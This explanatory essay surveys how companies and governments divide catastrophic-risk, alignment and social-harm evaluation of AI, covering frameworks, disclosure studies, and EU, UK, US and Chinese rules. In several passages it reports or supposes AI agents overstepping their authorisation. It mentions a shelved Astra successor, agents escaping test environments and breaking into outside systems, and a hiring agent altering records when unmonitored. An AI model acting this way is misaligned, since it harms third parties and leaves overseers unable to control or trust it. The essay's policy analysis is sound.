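OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework then requires safeguards even when only its own staff use the model. The company encrypted stored copies of Astra, monitored all its work with software tools, and paused any work that didn't comply. Because of the possible cyber danger,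 it also required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It had planned to give only a group of testers the most advanced hacking functions at first. Reaching the highest threshold therefore changed how OpenAI released the model but did not prevent the release. Anthropic does something similar with its most capable model. The company's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

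No comparable threshold applies to most social harms. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 when users asked for help with tracking and surveillance or with covert influence campaigns. Anthropic reported this and released the model. When Claude Fable 5 did worse on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic fixed most of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. That may have been the right remedy, and a quick one, but no published rule required the company to find one before release. OpenAI has some minimum standard, since it says its tests of harmful answers check that Astra's behaviour "meets our safety bar". But it doesn't give that standard next to the scores, so readers can't tell whether a model passed easily or only just.

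Social harm can still block a release. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' impressions. This was a real change, because OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. But it is harder for outsiders to check whether a company has weighed its testers' impressions than whether a model has crossed a threshold on a test.

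Companies also hold models back when their frameworks don't require it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview and stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. A framework isn't always a firm minimum either, because the company writes the thresholds it has to meet. In 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that the old threshold covered any model that would significantly help an attacker, while the new one covers only a model that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. The new threshold is harder to reach, because a model could help in other ways, such as speeding up the work of experts an attacker already has. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 because its weaknesses limit its ability to replace such expertise. A finding that a model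 is below a threshold may therefore reflect a change in the threshold as well as the model's limits.

Competition can also weaken a company's safety requirements. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Persuasion leaves the list

The same 2025 revision removed persuasion, one of four main categories in 2023, from the list of risks that OpenAI's framework tracks. The revised list covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

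Under the new rules, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

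There is a good case for the change. A framework based on capability thresholds needs a point where danger rises sharply, and it is hard to say how persuasive a model must be before it needs the same protection as one that can help make a virus. A long list of vague risks could also distract staff from risks that might kill thousands of people.

The drawback is that persuasion does its damage gradually. If a chatbot talked to 100 million voters and changed one vote in every thousand, it would move 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, although no single conversation would look dangerous. Such harms are central to Kasirzadeh's theory of accumulative risk, and a rule that covers only immediate or irreversible harm tends to exclude them. OpenAI's other measures also work differently from a threshold, which would have required the company to measure a model's persuasiveness before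 release and strengthen its safeguards if the model proved too persuasive. A ban on political campaigning, for example, restrains only users who obey it or get caught.

Anthropic still tests for something close to this. It measured how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports the result under agent safety, separately from the evaluations for its framework, but readers can still see that the ability has grown.

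### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards even though its hacking ability reached the company's highest threshold, but held back its successor because of how it behaved. This is the clearest recent case of an alignment result stopping a release, and it suggests that a strict division between severe risks that block a release and everything else is too simple. A model that oversteps its instructions is much more dangerous if it can also break into well-protected systems. The hiring agent, for example, might open a file it had no permission to read, which would be a nuisance if the model were weak but a serious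 security breach if it were strong.

OpenAI's standards are less clear from this case. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though AISI had seen it attack targets outside its task in simulation, so such behavior doesn't automatically disqualify a model. The shelved GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Without a system card for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't compare the two models. Companies usually publish a card when they release a model, so the public is least likely to see full results when they are serious enough to stop a release.

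### What developers leave out about social harm

Two cards from two leading companies can't show what is normal. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They gathered these between July and October 2025, so neither of the September 2026 cards is included. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, according to whether it covered the subject and in how much detail. They also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models.

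Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had also declined over time, but partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025.

The large gap between the two averages is probably due in part to how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, such as bias, and a paper found by searching for bias will nearly always discuss it at length. They included developers' release reports, which cover everything about a model, whether or not the reports mentioned bias. The decline over time is better evidence that something has gone wrong, because it comes from comparing developers' reports with earlier ones of the same kind.

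Outsiders with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the training cost, how much electricity it used, and how the data labellers were treated. According to the interviews, developers give these disclosures low priority unless they help win users or comply with a rule. An employer might ask for a bias test before buying the hiring agent, because a discriminatory tool could get the employer sued, but few employers would ask what the developer paid the people who rated the agent's answers.

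The scores measure detail, not quality, so a long description of a badly designed bias test would score well. Reuel and colleagues also left out the evaluations that METR, Apollo Research and AISI carry out with developers, because these deal with subjects such as biological weapons. Their study therefore can't show whether developers report catastrophic risks any better, or whether attention to those risks caused the decline in reporting on bias.

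Some members of the coalition behind the study have worked on models or evaluations that it scored. Reuel and colleagues disclose this and say they treated all the material the same way.

### What company researchers study

Companies' research papers show a similar imbalance. Strauss and colleagues found that these papers have shifted towards alignment and away from bias. The shift matters because other researchers cite the companies' papers heavily. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the five companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the six universities produced 3,578, after adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution. The companies' papers had 119,845 citations, or about 78 per paper, and the universities' had 78,858, or about 22 per paper.

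Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company gains little by publishing evidence that its product misleads or harms people, and the evidence might help someone sue it. Lawsuits allege that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that research on products in use might have caught such problems earlier. Their explanation is plausible, but companies may also favor testing before release because it is easier and lets them fix faults before anyone is hurt.

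Their count also excludes system cards, where companies report many of their tests for bias and users' wellbeing. A company could therefore have moved this work from papers to cards without doing less of it. But Reuel and colleagues examined the cards and found that reporting on bias had fallen there too, which is evidence against that explanation.

Lack of access to data is a bigger obstacle than the number of papers. Developers have logs of what users asked, reports of what went wrong, and details of how they adjusted each model, but outsiders see almost none of this. Even a developer may know little about products that other companies build on its model. Strauss and colleagues note that many of the protections in ChatGPT or the Claude app may be missing when another business connects directly to the underlying model, and that hardly anyone has studied how well those businesses replace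 them. The hiring agent could be such a product. The model's developer might have tested the model thoroughly while the start-up selling the agent tested nothing.

To fix this, Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers structured access to data from products in use. They also recommend legal protection, since companies may otherwise fear that the data will be used against them in court.

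### Companies that buy AI

Most large companies use AI that somebody else has built. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines which of 24 AI risks large companies publicly acknowledge. The study covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. It drew on 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model made the initial classifications, and people checked every one.

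Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the share is 62% among the largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

Most of these are social harms. Weapons are probably on the list because the category includes ordinary cyberattacks that use AI, which could target any large company, rather than because supermarkets and banks are worried about engineered viruses. Almost no company mentioned the risks that a panel of 272 experts had placed among the most severe, such as dangerous capabilities, a race between developers that sacrifices safety, and the concentration of power among those who control AI.

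A company that only uses AI can reasonably leave some of these risks out of its annual report. A retailer can't do much about a race between AI developers, and the report is supposed to tell investors what might hurt the retailer. The omissions are harder to excuse for companies that build general-purpose AI, of which 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Companies in the roles that the experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to mention it.

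These developers differ from the two that published the September system cards, which discuss misalignment at length. One reason is that the study covers only listed companies, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic. Another is that system cards are written largely for people who follow AI closely, while annual reports are written for investors, who already know that discrimination leads to lawsuits and may never have heard of misalignment. The same company could emphasise catastrophic risk in its system card and social harm in its annual report.

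Acknowledging a risk is also much easier than managing it, and Saeri and colleagues counted any statement that a risk exists or is relevant, even if the company described no response. A developer that warns investors about discrimination every year would be counted even if it published less and less about how biased its models are. A company may also be managing a risk without mentioning it. Saeri and colleagues asked 173 of the companies for corrections or missing documents, and only 16 replied.

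They recommend that every company report on a standard set of risks, plus those that match its industry and its role in making or using AI, and say what it is doing about each one. To show why the role matters, they give the example of a hospital that uses an image model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to inspect returned goods. The hospital's patients could be harmed if the model is less accurate on darker skin, while the retailer could lose money to fraudsters who learn to fool it. Neither trained the model, and neither did an employer who buys the hiring agent. The employer can publish how many men and women the agent shortlists, but it relies on the developer to find out whether the agent alters records when it isn't being monitored.

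## How do governments divide or combine the three?

Governments can require developers to share what they find. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that sells hiring software will need a written agreement with the supplier of its AI model, setting out what information and help the supplier must give. But most laws and public institutions deal either with harm to individuals or with catastrophe, and rarely with alignment except where a failure could cause one of these.

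### Europe: one law, two timetables

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The next tier covers "high-risk" uses, which could seriously endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software, so the hiring agent is almost certainly high-risk.

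According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus, the duties for high-risk systems address bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor accuracy, outside attacks and a lack of transparency. An inspector could therefore ask both whether the agent turns away qualified women and whether it alters interview records. For an ordinary product, these duties come closer than most laws to combining social-harm evaluation with alignment.

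A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Omnibus left that part on schedule but postponed the high-risk duties:

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
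| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, including hiring | From 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

The Commission can therefore already fine the developer of the agent's underlying model over systemic risk, but the company selling the agent has another year before its high-risk duties begin. The Omnibus attributes this later date to practical delays rather than a decision to put catastrophic risk first. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that will supervise them.

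That explanation is plausible because the two jobs differ so much in size. The experts who led drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. The high-risk rules cover employers, banks, schools and many others, and need working authorities in every member state. They also cover AI in critical infrastructure, so the delay affected more than social harms. Not every critic wanted the old timetable back. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus merely bought time.

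The delay could still leave job applicants with less protection for years. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could launch its hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the new requirements. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, but the Commission considers existing law insufficient, partly because people often can't learn why an AI system made a decision.

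The Omnibus did make it easier to test for bias. An employer can't compare shortlisting rates by ethnicity without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which is among the data that European law protects most strictly. The Omnibus doesn't require employers to look for bias, but it lets them use such data to find and correct it, provided that no other data would do, nobody else gets access, and they delete the data afterwards.

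The new ban on intimate images also shows that a law can treat a social harm much as developers' frontier safety frameworks treat weapons. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a developer breaks the law if it designed its system to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its safeguards don't reliably prevent them. The developer therefore has to know what its system can do and whether its safeguards work, though the system's ability to make such images doesn't by itself break the law.

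### Europe's four named risks

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they meet their duties on systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

1. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
2. Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
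3. Large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first three closely match what OpenAI and Anthropic test for under their own frameworks. The fourth is an addition, since OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework the same year. The code also covers alignment, because it lists misalignment as a possible cause of loss of control.

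Signatories must also list other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They must consider such things as discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment, and then decide which of the listed risks are systemic. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model.

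Many social harms don't easily meet the first of these conditions. A much older and weaker model can also reject qualified women, so a developer could reasonably decide that biased shortlisting isn't specific to advanced models. The developer doesn't have to make that decision about bioweapons, because they are already on the list. Other social harms might meet the condition, for example if only very capable chatbots could make millions of people emotionally dependent on them. The code also names discriminatory bias, along with misalignment, as a possible source of systemic risk, so developers can't simply ignore it.

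MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* shows that this arrangement was already in an earlier draft, which put privacy, surveillance and other threats to fundamental rights among the additional risks to consider.

The code requires evidence that comes mostly from catastrophic-risk management. Signatories write scenarios for each risk, set levels at which they will add safeguards, and test their models. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about, and must try to prevent the model from deliberately doing badly. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far.

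### Who receives the evidence?

Signatories send their reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Each company gives the office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, so the office should see more than the public does.

Evidence about high-risk systems usually goes to a national authority instead. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that in Germany this will mainly be the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, while the financial regulator BaFin will cover AI used in financial services. An equality body investigating the hiring agent could ask the national authority for the company's documents, and the authority would have to respond without undue delay. The equality body could also ask the company directly if it already has the power to do so.

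The Omnibus brings some of this evidence together by having the AI Office supervise both a general-purpose model and the systems that the same company builds on it, with some exceptions. If OpenAI sold its own hiring agent, for example, the AI Office could probably examine the model for loss of control and the agent for discrimination. If a start-up built the agent on OpenAI's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent. National authorities would still supervise employers in both cases.

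### Europe's first test case

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release.

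The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In early November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

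It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during tests and the Act exempts some research. Lawyers dispute how far it reaches (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports that reading, since it calls for risk assessment before release as well as after. But the code is only a guide to complying with the Act and can't extend what the Act covers.

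In early December 2026, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

### Britain renames its institute

Britain set up the first publicly backed AI safety institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said in a statement, quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

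People disagreed about how much had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted its focus had been on security from the start. That is only partly right, because the institute's founding document had included "societal impacts" among the subjects it would evaluate. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" and the objections of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, which it considers risky in themselves.

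Work on alignment continued under the new name. Ten days after the announcement, the government told Parliament, citing that year's *International AI Safety Report*, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The institute has since studied some social harms too. Its researchers worked on a study of political persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people talked to 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. The institute has also surveyed people in Britain about using AI for emotional support. Its security work therefore overlaps a good deal with social-harm evaluation, but its stated remit still does not cover whether the hiring agent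 treats women fairly.

That question falls to Britain's existing regulators. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 whose responsibilities touch on AI, none of them dedicated to it. The regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that new legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

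A UK parliamentary committee examined what regulation might be needed to protect human rights from AI (UK Parliament, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*). In September 2026 it called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, but the government had promised a much narrower law. According to evidence published by UK Parliament, the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and such a bill would do little about systems people already use.

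There is a reasonable case against a single regulator. In a House of Lords debate in June, the Conservative peer Lord Harper argued that existing regulators should apply shared principles and balance them against growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A body that already handles discrimination can judge a biased manager and biased software by the same standard. But none of the 13 regulators is likely to treat an agent that alters its own records as its responsibility, and the institute that could investigate such an agent has no regulations to enforce.

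### The United States: federal retreat and state laws

The American government made a similar change four months after Britain, in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The next month, the administration's AI plan called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk. The administration was still concerned about some kinds of bias, as the same plan called for AI models to be free of "ideological bias".

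State and city laws now cover much of what the federal government leaves out, but usually one kind of harm at a time:

| Law | Harm | What companies must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | A safety framework and reports of critical incidents | The public gets the framework, and the state's emergency office gets the reports |
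| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | Suicide, self-harm and harm to children from companion chatbots | A procedure for suicidal users and, from July 2027, annual reports | The public gets the procedure, and the state's suicide prevention office gets the reports |
| Illinois's HB 3773, since January 2026 | Discrimination by AI used in employment | Notice that the employer is using AI | Workers and applicants |
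| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Catastrophes caused by the most advanced models | A safety framework and incident reports | The public gets the framework, and a new state office gets the reports |
| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Discrimination by hiring software | A yearly independent bias audit | The public, through the employer's website |

These laws can all apply to one product without covering everything that might go wrong with it. Suppose a Californian employer uses the hiring agent. SB 53 might apply to the developer of the agent's underlying model, and the state's civil rights rules would apply if the agent discriminated. SB 243 wouldn't apply, since it exempts ordinary business tools. If the agent altered its interview records without favouring any group or causing a disaster, none of these laws would clearly require anyone to report it. The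 employer might be able to sue if it discovered the changes.

A law aimed at one harm can also do little about it. New York City's audits of hiring software compare selection rates between groups, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The European Commission's draft guidelines would close a similar loophole in the EU. According to Legal 500, involving a person in the decision would not by itself stop a hiring system from being high-risk.

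Federal policy is also more accepting of state laws against some social harms than others. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. In the order, he criticised a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and called for a federal law that would override many state rules but not those protecting children.

### China's rules on human-like services

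China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services cover harms similar to those in SB 243, but they intervene much more in how people use a chatbot. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft applied to AI that imitates a human personality and engages users emotionally. It would have required companies to watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence and step in when they found them. Companies would also have had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship.

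This comes closer than the American laws to regulating sycophancy, which may make users more dependent. It also requires companies to monitor private conversations. The draft required services with at least a million registered users to carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator, and it banned content that endangers national security. The rules might therefore protect lonely teenagers but make it more dangerous for dissidents to confide in a chatbot.

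### One report for all three

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers parts of all three kinds of work. More than 100 experts contributed, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report groups risks by how the harm arises. Malicious use includes both fake sexual images and biological weapons, malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

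This grouping makes connections easier to see, since a government adviser who looks up loss of control finds it next to the ordinary failures of AI agents, which may have similar causes. But the report leaves out bias as a subject, so even the broadest of these official efforts doesn't cover the hiring agent's most obvious harm.

Combining the subjects is also much easier in a report than in a law. The writers summarise evidence without recommending particular policies, so they don't have to decide which companies should pay for an audit or which agency should get more staff. A government has to make those decisions even if it follows the evidence in every chapter.

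### Did separate laws cause neglect?

Separate laws could lead politicians to pass one, consider AI dealt with, and neglect the other risks. They could also be easier to pass, because a bill about suicide and a bill about bioweapons can each attract supporters who would never agree on a combined bill.

California is the best evidence that separate laws on catastrophic risk and social harm can both pass. In autumn 2025, its governor signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on chatbots, within about two weeks of each other. But no comparable combined bill came to a vote, so we don't know whether one would have failed. SB 53 may also have become law because it required less of companies than the catastrophic-risk bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

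The EU did the opposite and put both sets of duties in one Act. They became law at the same time but didn't stay on the same timetable. Britain has neither a general AI law nor a law on frontier models, so separate laws can't explain any neglect there. The more likely causes are the institute's narrow remit and the regulators' lack of money.

All three governments have given intimate images and child safety higher priority than discrimination. The EU hurried through a ban on intimate images, Britain kept child sexual abuse within its institute's remit, and Trump's order spared state laws on child safety. But the EU postponed the duties that deal most directly with discrimination, Britain's institute set bias aside, and the American administration attacked a state law against discrimination.

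Politics is a better explanation for this pattern than concern about catastrophe, which would presumably draw attention away from child safety as well as from discrimination. Almost nobody defends software that makes sexual images of children, but people disagree strongly about what counts as discrimination and how much employers should spend to prevent it.

Competition for staff could still cause neglect inside a single agency. The experts who led work on the EU's code wanted the Commission to have 200 people implementing the Act, with 100 of them in its AI safety unit. That may be sensible, since testing frontier models requires rare skills, but it would leave only half the staff for everything else. It won't be possible to compare how strictly the EU enforces the two sets of duties for at least another year, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.
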